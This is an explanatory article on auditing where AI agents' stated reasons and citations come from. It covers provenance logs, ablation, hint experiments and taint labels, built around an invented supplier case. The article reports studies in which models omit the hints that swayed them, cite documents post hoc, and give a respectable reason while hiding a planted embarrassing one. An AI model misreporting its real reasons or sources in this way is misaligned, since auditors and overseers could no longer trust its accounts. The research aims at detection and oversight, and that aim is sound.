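# Tracing where an AI agent's stated reasons came from

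## What it means for a reason to come from a source

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. A *stated reason* is text the agent writes, in its visible reasoning or its reply, to justify an action or an answer. For example, an agent comparing suppliers might reject one "because its outages doubled last quarter". The agent may have taken that reason from a report, another agent's message, a note it saved a month ago or its training, and the text often does not show which. Tracing a stated reason means working out where it came from. Auditors and engineers care about this because several agents that give the same reason may all be repeating one mistaken document, and because nobody can fix a faulty input without knowing which one it was.

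### How an agent comes to write a reason

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, combines the instructions, tool descriptions and user's request into one prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates more tokens one at a time. If these form a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead.

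A model's *context* is all the text it reads before it writes its next output. Late in a run, the context can hold instructions, retrieved documents, tool results, messages from other agents ("peers"), entries from a memory file and the agent's own earlier reasoning, which Codex feeds back in. Labels separate these items. Codex, for example, gives each one a role, and system messages outrank user messages. But the model receives all of them as a single sequence of tokens, and its output is more tokens, with no pointer back to the items that shaped them.

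The context also has a maximum size, so agents shorten what they keep in it. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a smaller list of items. Other agents save notes and load them later, or give part of the work to a sub-agent. Anthropic says a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Each of these steps can act as a *relay*, which passes on a reason that began earlier. The agent can then repeat a claim from a document that is no longer in its context, or never was. Tracing the claim back to that document requires the *trajectory*, the ordered record of the run's instructions, thoughts, tool calls, results, messages and actions.

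### An invented case

Suppose a company has an analyst agent choose a supplier. The analyst retrieves a report, R, which lists four outages at Supplier A two quarters ago and eight last quarter. A peer agent, P, has also read R and sends the analyst a message that includes the words "A's outages doubled". The analyst reads both R and P's message, then rejects Supplier A "because its outages doubled last quarter". The model underneath the analyst may also have become biased against A in training.

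The company, the agents and the figures are invented. A *source* is any item a reason could have come from. The candidate sources in this case are R, P's message and the model's training.

### Exposure, resemblance, support and influence

Saying that an agent's reason came from a source can mean four things. *Exposure* means the source was in the agent's context before it gave the reason. *Resemblance* means the source and the reason are similar in wording or meaning. *Support* means the source's content is evidence that the reason is true. *Influence* means the reason would have been different, or less likely, without the source.

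The analyst was exposed to both R and P's message. P's message resembles the stated reason much more closely, since R contains two numbers and no word like "doubled". R supports the reason, because eight is twice four. P's message supports it only as far as P is reliable, and it adds nothing to R's support because P got the figure from R. The facts of the case don't show whether R or P's message influenced the analyst.

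*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record an agent's run as a graph of typed links, gives separate tests for exposure, support and influence. Exposure can be checked in the harness's log. If a search returned ten passages and the harness passed them all on, the agent was exposed to all ten, but this doesn't establish support or influence. Someone who knows nothing about the run can judge support by reading the source and the claim, provided there is an agreed threshold for how much evidence is enough. Testing influence requires a comparison with what would have happened without the source. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) had already drawn a similar distinction between sources that corroborate an output, regardless of which model wrote it, and training sources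 that contributed to it.

Examples show that the four are distinct. R would support the claim about A's outages even if it were in an archive no agent had ever opened, so support does not require exposure. A travel policy in the analyst's context gives exposure but presumably none of the other three. A news story about another company whose "outages doubled last quarter" resembles the analyst's reason almost word for word, but the analyst never read it and it is not evidence about A.

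An auditor should worry most about a source that influences an action without supporting it. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that issues a refund as soon as a user asks about a delayed shipment. The agent's memory holds a record of earlier refunds that earned high ratings. This record drives the action but doesn't justify it, since the user only wanted an update. The record also hardly resembles the request, so a search for similar wording could easily miss it.

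Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, deliberately made an irrelevant passage resemble a model's answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, five retrieved passages and had it end each sentence of its answer with a citation. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon, which has nothing to do with the film, even though the Ledger article was still in the context. The citation moved in this way for between 9% and 15% of the claims they tested across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a fourth set built from web pages. The cartoon passage cannot have been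 the source of the answer, because the model had already given that answer before the four words were added, but it did influence the citation. Tracing a source therefore always requires asking whether it influenced the answer, the reason or the reference attached to it.

A source can pass every check on its text without having affected the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. A model that learned the answer in training writes "Berlin", then finds a retrieved document that says the same and cites it. The document was in the context, and it resembles and supports the answer, but the model would have written "Berlin" without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was in the context, supports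 the statement and had a causal effect on it. A reader who compares the citation with the document can check only whether the document supports the statement.

A source can influence a reason through the context only if something carrying its content was in the context. Even if the analyst had never opened R, the counts in R could have reached it through P's message. A source can also influence a reason through training, which requires no exposure.

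### Log-probability and ablation

"Less likely" has an exact meaning here. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and software usually draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence *y*, given a context *x*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. Such products become minute for long sentences, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

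log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This sum is the *log-probability* of the sentence. It is zero for a text the model is certain to write and more negative for less likely texts. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 have a joint probability of 0.1 and a natural log-probability of about −2.3.

*Ablation* means removing or replacing a source and measuring how the output changes. One can let the agent run again without the source and see what it does, but with random draws two runs may differ even on identical contexts, so a single changed run proves little. The alternative is to hold the output fixed and ask how likely it was. Qian and colleagues do this for an action *a* and a sentence *s* from the agent's history:

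Drop(s) = log p(a | context) − log p(a | context without s)

If deleting P's message lowers the probability of the analyst's sentence from 0.1 to 0.02, the log-probability falls from −2.3 to −3.9. This drop of 1.6 means that the sentence has become five times less likely, but it applies only to that exact wording. Without P's message, the analyst might just as readily give the same reason in other words, such as "outages rose from four to eight", and the original sentence would still show a drop.

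An ablation also needs a baseline run in which nothing relevant has changed. In one variant of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan planted the four words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because the selection rule picked passages that the model was already citing. Without that baseline, the 79% to 90% rate would look like proof that the planted words attract citations.

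### Where a reason can originate

The simplest source of a reason is a single item in the context, such as an instruction, a document, a tool output, a peer's message, a memory entry, or the agent's own earlier reasoning. If the analyst wrote "A looks unreliable" near the start of a run, it will read that remark again later and may mistake a guess for a finding.

Two agents can also agree because their claims share an origin. The analyst may have worked out the doubling from R by itself, as P did, which makes R a common source. Or it may have taken the claim from P without attending to R's numbers, which makes P's message a relay. The analyst's sentence would be the same in both cases, and in both, two agents saying "doubled" does not amount to two pieces of evidence.

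*In-weight knowledge*, what the model learned in training and can state without reading it in the context, is harder to pin down. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026)

 describes the difficulty: when a model recalls an answer and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the input and output alone do not reveal this. Ablation offers some help, because an answer that survives the removal of every document that contains it probably came from training. Which part of the training is another matter. Worledge and colleagues point out that methods for finding influential training texts may flag ones whose content has nothing to do with the output. For the analyst, timing narrows things down. A model whose training ended before last quarter cannot have learned last quarter's outages from it, though a bad opinion of A could still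 have tipped the decision.

The last origin is a reason that the agent composes after it has already decided. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such decisions in two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to choose whether to call a tool. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, and it predicted the choice with high accuracy before the model wrote any reasoning. They then shifted the activations towards the opposite choice. The strongest shift reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction, and the written reasoning often argued for the new decision. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. The unaltered model declines, while the altered model produces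 reasoning that leads it to set the volume to 100.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, reached a similar result without using the model's internals. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and forced an immediate answer. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and almost never when the task was to pick a tool.

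Not every decision forms this early. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports on a model that must decide whether to intervene. When the model reasons first, probes can hardly read the decision until near the end of the reasoning, where their accuracy rises sharply. When it answers without reasoning, probes can read the decision from the start. So an auditor cannot assume that a decision came before the reasoning or after it. The studies that found early decisions also used models far smaller than the leading ones.

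Even if the analyst had decided to reject A before it wrote anything, its mention of the outages would still have a source. R or P's message would then have influenced the sentence but not the rejection.

### What an auditor could ask about one sentence

| Question | What the facts of the case settle |
|---|---|
| Had the analyst read R and P's message before it wrote the sentence? | Yes, both. |
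| Which source is closest in wording? | P's message. |
| Did A's outages double? | Yes, if R's counts are right. |
| Is a doubling good enough grounds to reject A? | Open. It depends on how serious the eight outages were and on the other suppliers' records. |
| Would the analyst have given this reason without R, without P's message, or without both? | Open. |
| Did it get the doubling from R directly or through P? | Open. |
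| Would it have rejected A anyway, and given some other reason? | Open. |

Different people need different rows. A manager who wants to know whether the rejection was sound can check R's counts and the other suppliers' records without examining the analyst's inner workings. If Supplier A complains of unfair treatment, it will care more about whether the analyst would have rejected it regardless of the outage figures. If the "8" in R is a typo, an engineer has to find every agent that picked up the figure, including any that never opened R and got it only from P.

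## What the agent says about its own sources

The easiest way to find out where the analyst got its reason is to read what it wrote or to ask it. An agent can name a source in a citation, in its visible reasoning, or in reply to a question such as "Where did you get the outage figures?" All of these are ordinary output, and a model writes "according to P" without checking any log of what influenced it. If someone asks about the figures after the run, the model generates a likely answer from whatever is still in its context. That answer may be right, but the model could have written much the same one about another agent's run.

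Agents often write nothing about their sources. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested open models on tasks in which an agent's memory contradicted its stored procedures. In 887 runs the model settled the conflict by calling a tool, and in 876 of those (98.8%) it wrote no text alongside the call. In 70% of the 506 runs that did contain text, the model mentioned neither the contradiction nor the source it had overridden.

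An agent may present a borrowed idea as its own. In *XYEval* (2026), users gave agents misleading suggestions, and a second model sorted the claims in the agents' traces. With the suggestions, agents stated the misleading idea in the first person, as in "I think…", more than twice as often. So if the analyst writes "I notice that A's outages doubled", the "I" does not rule out P.

### The hint experiment

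To measure how often models mention what influenced them, researchers plant an influence of their own. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Put the question to the model with no hint and record its answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
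3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of these mention the hint.

Because of step 3, a missing mention counts as an omission, meaning that the hint changed the answer and the model left it out. In some of the 10,276 cases Young scored, though, the answer may have changed for another reason. Any added text can change a model's answer to a hard question, and Young compared the hinted runs with runs that had no added text, not with runs that had an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint.

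The result also depends on how acknowledgments are counted. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Young's other method, which used a keyword search and then a panel of three models for cases without a match, gave 82.6%. The gap was largest for the professor hint, at 53.9% with the judge and 97.3% with the other method. The keyword search accepted any mention of an expert's opinion, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A trace that mentions the professor but contains a separate argument for C could therefore be counted by the search and rejected by the judge. The judge's criterion is better for tracing a source, because a mention alone shows only exposure, which the harness's log would show anyway.

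By the judge's scoring, the rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. Models acknowledged a hint about illicit access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases. They were least likely to acknowledge the professor's opinion and a claim that they had picked the same option in an earlier conversation (35.5%). Those two hints are the closest to what an agent like the analyst regularly reads, which is other agents' opinions and its own saved conclusions.

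Young then counted keywords separately in the reasoning and the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its thinking traces and 0.0% of its answers. The averages for all 12 models were about 87.5% and 28.6%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. Another possible explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that consists of a letter can't mention the hint. In either case, a person who sees only the answer will miss most of what the reasoning contained. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their steps, so the reasoning is also becoming a less complete record.

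### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, had already objected to the usual interpretation of hint experiments. They reran the experiment on three small models, and at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted one came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They argued that such reasoning may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts of a network, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out, and the hint may be one of them.

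They reasoned that if a model omits a hint only because it is compressing, then some of its attempts at the same question should mention it. So they sampled 128 responses per question. Let *n* be the number of responses whose answer moved to the hint, and *c* the number of those that mention it. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* such responses mentions the hint:

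faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* responses omit the hint. If 4 of 40 responses mention it, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 88%.

The results differed by type of hint. When the hint came from a professor, faithful@16 was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4b and below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was an answer hidden in a metadata tag, or black squares marking the suggested option, the measure barely rose with *k*. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, it rose for all three types, but less for the tag and the squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that explanations that leave out the professor are often incomplete rather than unfaithful, and that real unfaithfulness shows up as a measure that barely rises with *k*.

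This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula itself produces a rise. A hint that a model mentions in one response out of ten will reach roughly 80% to 90% at *k* = 16, and one that it mentions in one response out of a thousand will stay near 2%. The curves could differ simply because models mention professors more often than tags. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would make all the curves grow alike, but that is true only if the underlying rates are similar. The judge model that detected mentions also had a precision of only 36% when checked against hand labels. Nearly two in three of the mentions it flagged were therefore false, and false mentions add up over 16 draws too.

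The auditor also has only one run that rejected Supplier A, and learning that the analyst would have named P in some other run doesn't explain this one. Still, rerunning the analyst a few times on the same context takes little compute, and any source it names in one of those runs is worth testing by ablation.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They took reasoning that a model had written under a hint without mentioning it, and placed it after the same question with the hint removed. They then measured

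indirect effect = average of [p(hinted answer | question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(hinted answer | question, reasoning written without it)]

For the professor hint, this was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint had changed the reasoning, and the reasoning by itself then pushed the model towards the hinted answer. Unless a model has fixed its answer before it starts writing, its reasoning can evidently affect its answer without mentioning what influenced that reasoning.

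That defense of written reasoning is fair, but it doesn't help much with tracing. P's message might lead the analyst to dwell on outages and then reject A because of them. The reasoning would be a real cause of the rejection, but P wouldn't be mentioned in it.

### Asking directly

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose topics where one item, here Einstein, appeared more than 99% of the time. At the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name) and some were extreme (he is a human, and I hate humans). The item then appeared between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the type of reason. They then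 asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" and counted the replies that gave the planted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Replies that gave the plausible reason | Replies that gave the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The other replies typically gave a respectable explanation, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. These rates are probably a little too low, because Hao and colleagues report one follow-up for every run with a planted reason, which would include runs where Einstein had stayed on the list and the model had nothing to confess. DeepSeek-R1 had the most of these runs. They can't explain the gap between the columns for Qwen3-235B, though, because it kept the item about equally rarely under both types of reason. A model may admit to an ordinary source but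 hide an embarrassing one, so an auditor who finds it honest on easy questions can't assume it will be honest on hard ones.

The location of the planted text also mattered. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues moved the same instruction into the user's prompt, and the model then attributed the omission to the user's request. It treated the decision as its own only when the text was in its reasoning. This doesn't settle whether models can recognize their own text, but it suggests a risk for agents that reread their notes. If the analyst had saved "A's outages doubled" without adding "according to P", it might later present the claim as its own finding.

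*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that made risky decisions in pairs. How much responsibility an agent assigned was only weakly related to how far it had compromised with its partner.

### Citations that come after the answer

As the Berlin example showed, an agent can cite a document that played no part in its answer. A citation still looks more reliable than a remark, because a reader can open the document. Wallat and colleagues point out that some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards, so the citations cannot show what the model used. Citations that the model writes together with its answer might be faithful, and Wallat and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment.

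Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model first answered real search questions using five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and asked again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. The abstract concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured how easily a pasted phrase attracts a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

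Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in 2026 and got much lower numbers. On the same collection of questions, the citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage for 14% of claims. They used a smaller model and a different rule for choosing the phrase, and they counted every answer, including those that did not repeat the phrase. In their baseline runs, models cited a random, undoctored passage in only 0.2% of cases, so the planted words caused nearly all of the effect in their study. The 55% figure from 2024 has no such baseline, and it concerns documents that the model was citing anyway.

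Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training search agents to find correct answers makes their citations more honest. They compared three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with the model that all three started from. None did better than that model, and R-Search did three percentage points worse on the questions built from web pages. This is unsurprising, since the training rewarded correct answers and did not penalize wrong citations. The test would probably have caught a change of seven points or more. However, it gave every agent the same five passages instead of letting it search, which is what these agents were trained to do.

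Clumsy instruction-following could also explain all these planting results. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the phrase once it was planted there. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility themselves and say they have not checked cases by hand to see how often it applies.

### Training citations to agree with ablation

If rewarding correct answers does nothing for citations, one can reward the citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, do this with ablation. Suppose a model has written a statement *r* from a context *C* and cited the sentences *E*. They compute the drop in the statement's log-probability when *E* is removed, and a second quantity:

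Hold = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C)

A large drop means that the model needed the cited sentences, and a hold near or above zero means that they were enough without the rest. The reward is the sum of the two, in which log p(r | C) cancels:

Reward = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

Say the analyst cites P's message. In the earlier example, deleting the message lowered the sentence's probability from 0.1 to 0.02. If the probability is 0.08 with P's message alone, the drop is 1.6, the hold is −0.2 and the reward is 1.4.

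Chuang and colleagues started with an eight-billion-parameter model that could already cite sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on about 2,000 examples to prefer these citations to its original ones. GPT-4o graded the results with an F1 score, which combines how fully the cited text supports each statement with how much of the cited text is relevant. Choosing the best of ten raised the score from 73.8 to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and the two together raised it to 79.1. The answers stayed about as accurate as before.

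The model could also learn to cite more text instead of choosing better citations. The highest-reward citations were slightly longer than the originals, and when a model was trained on them directly, its citations grew from about 84 tokens to 153. On one set of questions, its score fell below where it had started. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by padding the rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished the good citations from the rejected ones.

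The reward measures influence, while GPT-4o's grades measure support, so the experiment shows that training on influence produces citations that support their statements better. Showing that the citations are also more faithful would take a separate test, such as planting phrases. SelfCite also inherits a weakness of ablation. If R and P's message are each enough for the analyst to write "doubled", removing either one changes little, and the reward doesn't clearly indicate which to cite.

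### Records that someone can check

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, ask for more than a citation. Their agent answers questions about images with the help of tools, and for every sentence of its answer it writes a record. The record names a tool call, the part of that tool's output which supports the sentence, and how the two are related: the sentence quotes the evidence, condenses it or infers something from it. Four checks follow:

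- The output has the right format, with at least one record for each sentence.
- The tool call took place.
- The cited evidence is genuine.
- The evidence supports the sentence in the way the record claims.

During training, the agent earns a reward only if its answer is correct and every record passes. It earns more if its records cite a larger share of its tool calls, which discourages pointless calls. Yu and colleagues also used ablation to choose their training examples. They removed each piece of cited evidence and discarded the example if the answer and the record stayed the same.

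The trained TRACER agent, built on an eight-billion-parameter model, answered 78.23% of the test questions correctly with 3,486 tool calls. The same model trained to use tools without writing records answered 70.94% correctly with 4,949 calls. TRACER's records scored 93.61% for traceability, up from 77.53% before the training stage that used the reward. The records can also reveal wasted work. In one example, an earlier version of the agent was asked when a manufacturer shown in a photograph first entered motorcycle racing. It called an image-description tool, a text reader and a search engine, but its records did not cite the text reader.

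Fabricating a source is much harder under this scheme, although a language model makes some of the judgments and can be wrong. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record doesn't prove the model used the evidence. The analyst could attach "A's outages doubled" to the retrieval of R, cite the figures four and eight, and label the relation an inference. That record would pass every check even if the analyst had copied the claim from P and never compared the numbers.

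TRACER's format makes this more likely because its records can cite only tool calls. The analyst could not name P unless the harness delivered P's messages as tool output. It also could not say that a sentence came from its training. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a faithful model would in that case cite itself or omit the citation, but under TRACER's rules the analyst loses the whole reward if any sentence lacks a record.

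## Recording what an agent read and when

An agent's account of its own sources may be wrong or missing. But the harness assembles every prompt the model reads, so it can keep a record that does not depend on what the agent writes. For later tracing, that record needs to identify each message, document, tool result and memory entry, and to show when it was read and which agent read it.

The log has to identify the exact content that was read. If someone corrects R at noon and the log holds only its file name, nobody can tell whether the analyst read the old figures or the new ones. Recording a hash solves this, because a hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The log also needs to identify the reader, because a document that P opened may never have reached the analyst. Harnesses filter and shorten what they hold, so the log should list what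 each model call received, which can be much less than the agent retrieved.

Items that pass between agents or sessions need a more detailed record. Wang and colleagues recommend storing each memory entry's writer and the evidence behind it, and recording each retrieval's query, the entries it returned and the step that used them. A message should include its sender, receiver and the evidence it cites. An auditor who found R cited in P's message would have good reason to doubt that P's figure was independent of R.

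Aryan and Ekaputra point out in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* that timestamps can't always separate parallel steps from consecutive ones, so their coding agent also links every action to the one before it. They call the result a causal chain, which is too strong, because in their sample record a blocked shell command links back to a test run that simply came first. Wang and colleagues don't link steps based on order alone, because consecutive steps may be unrelated.

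### From a log to a graph

Wang and colleagues convert the log into a graph with two sorts of node. Items have content that one can compare with other content, while steps have an actor and a time. A log line for a tool call becomes two nodes, the call and its output. Nine types of link connect the nodes:

| Link | Meaning | In the supplier case | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | The analyst's writing step used R and P's message | Log |
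| Generate | A step produced an item | P's writing step generated P's message | Log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | None | Log, if the store keeps versions |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | P's message derives from R | Comparing the contents, or the agent's own statement |
| Depend on | A step would have gone differently without something | Open | Rerunning without it |
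| Trigger | A step would not have happened at all without something | Open | Rerunning, or the log if the harness starts the step automatically |
| Support | An item is evidence for a claim or action | R supports the stated reason | Judgment |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | None, unless a corrected report turns up | Judgment |
| Invalidate | Newer, authoritative evidence makes a claim, memory entry or step unusable | None, unless a corrected report turns up | Judgment |

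R is the starting point of the graph for the supplier case. P's writing step used R and generated P's message. The analyst's writing step used R, P's message and a travel policy that happened to be in its context, and generated the sentence about outages. The step that rejected Supplier A then used that sentence. Two paths therefore run from R to the sentence, one direct and one through P. The harness can log every link on both paths, but not whether the sentence depended on either.

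Even a record of every token would not establish any "depend on" links. Wang and colleagues advise logging at the level of steps and putting the remaining resources into the ability to replay runs and a procedure for judging support.

### The process view and the support view

Wang and colleagues call the full graph the process view. They also define a smaller support view for readers who only want to know whether the evidence backs the claims. It keeps the support, contradict, invalidate and derive links and drops the other five types. It also adds a "candidate" link wherever content could have flowed from an item to a claim through some step but nobody has yet judged whether the item supports the claim.

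In the supplier case, the support view keeps the links from R and from P's message to the analyst's sentence, as well as the link showing that P's message derives from R. It also gains a candidate link from the travel policy to the sentence about outages, because the policy was an input to the writing step that generated that sentence. A candidate link means only that the content was available.

The support view omits the analyst's reading history. Suppose in a second run the analyst never opened R and got the figure only from P. R still supports the sentence and P's message still derives from R, so both runs have the same support view. An auditor who wants to know whether the analyst checked P's claim against the report needs the process view. In a worked example by Wang and colleagues, the support view drops 13 of the 20 links and adds four candidates.

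### Rebuilding the links afterwards

Ordinary logs rarely contain such links. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) reconstruct them from other information in the log. If one tool call returned a file name, storage number or web address and a later call has the same string in its arguments, their software draws a firm link. Weaker overlaps, such as a shared search term, become candidates for a language model to review, and the software rejects any proposed link that runs backwards in time. The graph shows whether each link rests on an exact match, an overlap or the model's judgment. A later call that names R's file would get a firm link to R. The words "its outages doubled" contain no identifier, so they could at most yield a candidate link.

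Wu and colleagues have hand-labeled 234 links in ten logs to test the method, and so far they report only that preliminary results are promising. They made their own test because the field has no shared one. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that covers, for the same run, the complete chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory to claims, actions and repairs. Citation benchmarks have labels for support, and security benchmarks have labels for whether a source influenced an action. Wang and colleagues searched by following citations outward from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some benchmarks.

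A complete benchmark would also be hard to score, because annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. One run may therefore have several defensible dependency graphs.

### What the records settle

A complete log shows what an agent read and when, which is enough to rule out some sources. If the analyst opened R a minute after it wrote the sentence, its own reading of R can't have influenced the sentence. If one agent borrowed a claim from another, the order of events can also show which one borrowed it. If P sent its message before the analyst had written anything, P didn't get the claim from the analyst.

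To rule R out altogether as a source, the auditor has to follow every path back from the sentence, including paths through P and saved notes, and find none that starts at R. Gaps in the log weaken that conclusion. For instance, someone may have pasted R's table into an email, which the log would list as a separate item with a different hash. The log also doesn't record what the model learned in training.

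When the log shows that the analyst read both R and P's message in time, it provides no further evidence of which one mattered.

### Marks that travel with the data

If the "8" in R is a typo, the engineer needs a list of everything the figure may have reached. *Label propagation* produces one by attaching a mark to data from a given origin and carrying it forward. The usual rule for an output *y* that a model wrote from inputs *x₁* to *xₙ* is

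marks(y) = marks(x₁) ∪ marks(x₂) ∪ … ∪ marks(xₙ)

so the output receives every mark that any input had. P's message gets R's mark because P had read R, and an agent that reads only P's message passes R's mark on in turn. Security engineers use the same rule to stop secret data from leaking and untrusted data from steering an agent. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell that stores the marks with each file, so that a later command which reads the file inherits them. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that also adds the marks of whatever determined that a step would run. Without such rules, an attacker could launder a suspicious text by having a model rewrite it.

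The marks soon cover almost everything. When an ordinary program adds two numbers, an engineer can see which variables went into the sum. A model's sentence doesn't show which parts of its context it drew on, so the safe assumption is that it drew on all of them. Once the analyst has read R, P's message and the travel policy, everything it writes carries all three marks, even a note thanking P. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and notes that it defeats the purpose of having labels. As long as the system tracks every route, the marks still give the engineer a complete list of what the typo could have affected, but most items on it may be unaffected.

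Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a better arrangement of agents could contain the spread of a "sensitive" mark. The simulation used no language model. Five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced the mark, and an agent that picked it up never lost it. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced the mark or ran under it. With four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points, and a ring raised it by about three, compared with direct connections between the agents that needed each other's results. Using more agents lowered the share, but in densely connected groups the number of connections to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. The mark still spread through direct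 connections, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove marks.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced a system called Fides, describes a way to put fewer marks on a response and credits the idea to other researchers. Software estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model rewrite the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only those messages' marks, because the model read nothing else while writing it. This works for an agent that is still running, but it doesn't tell an auditor what influenced the original response.

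In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) start from the finished log instead. Their system, NeuroTaint, stores marks together with memory entries so that the marks outlast the session. In one case, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on day one and puts it in a report on day four. Without the stored mark, nothing would connect the report to the saved forecast. For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint checks whether the action resembles the marked source. If it finds no resemblance, it tests whether the action would still have happened without that source.

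On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint detected flows from sources to actions with an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides. F1 penalizes both missed flows and false alarms. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow their system handles, and their version of Fides may be weak. They report that it misses a case where a poisoned search result makes the agent call a different tool, but the union rule would have marked that call.

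### Records that someone could have altered

A log's reliability depends on the people who hold it. Wang and colleagues found no report of signing or other protection against tampering in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed, so whoever runs the agent could delete or reorder entries. This hardly matters to an engineer debugging their own system, but it matters a great deal if Supplier A alleges unfair treatment, because the company that holds the log is then a party to the dispute.

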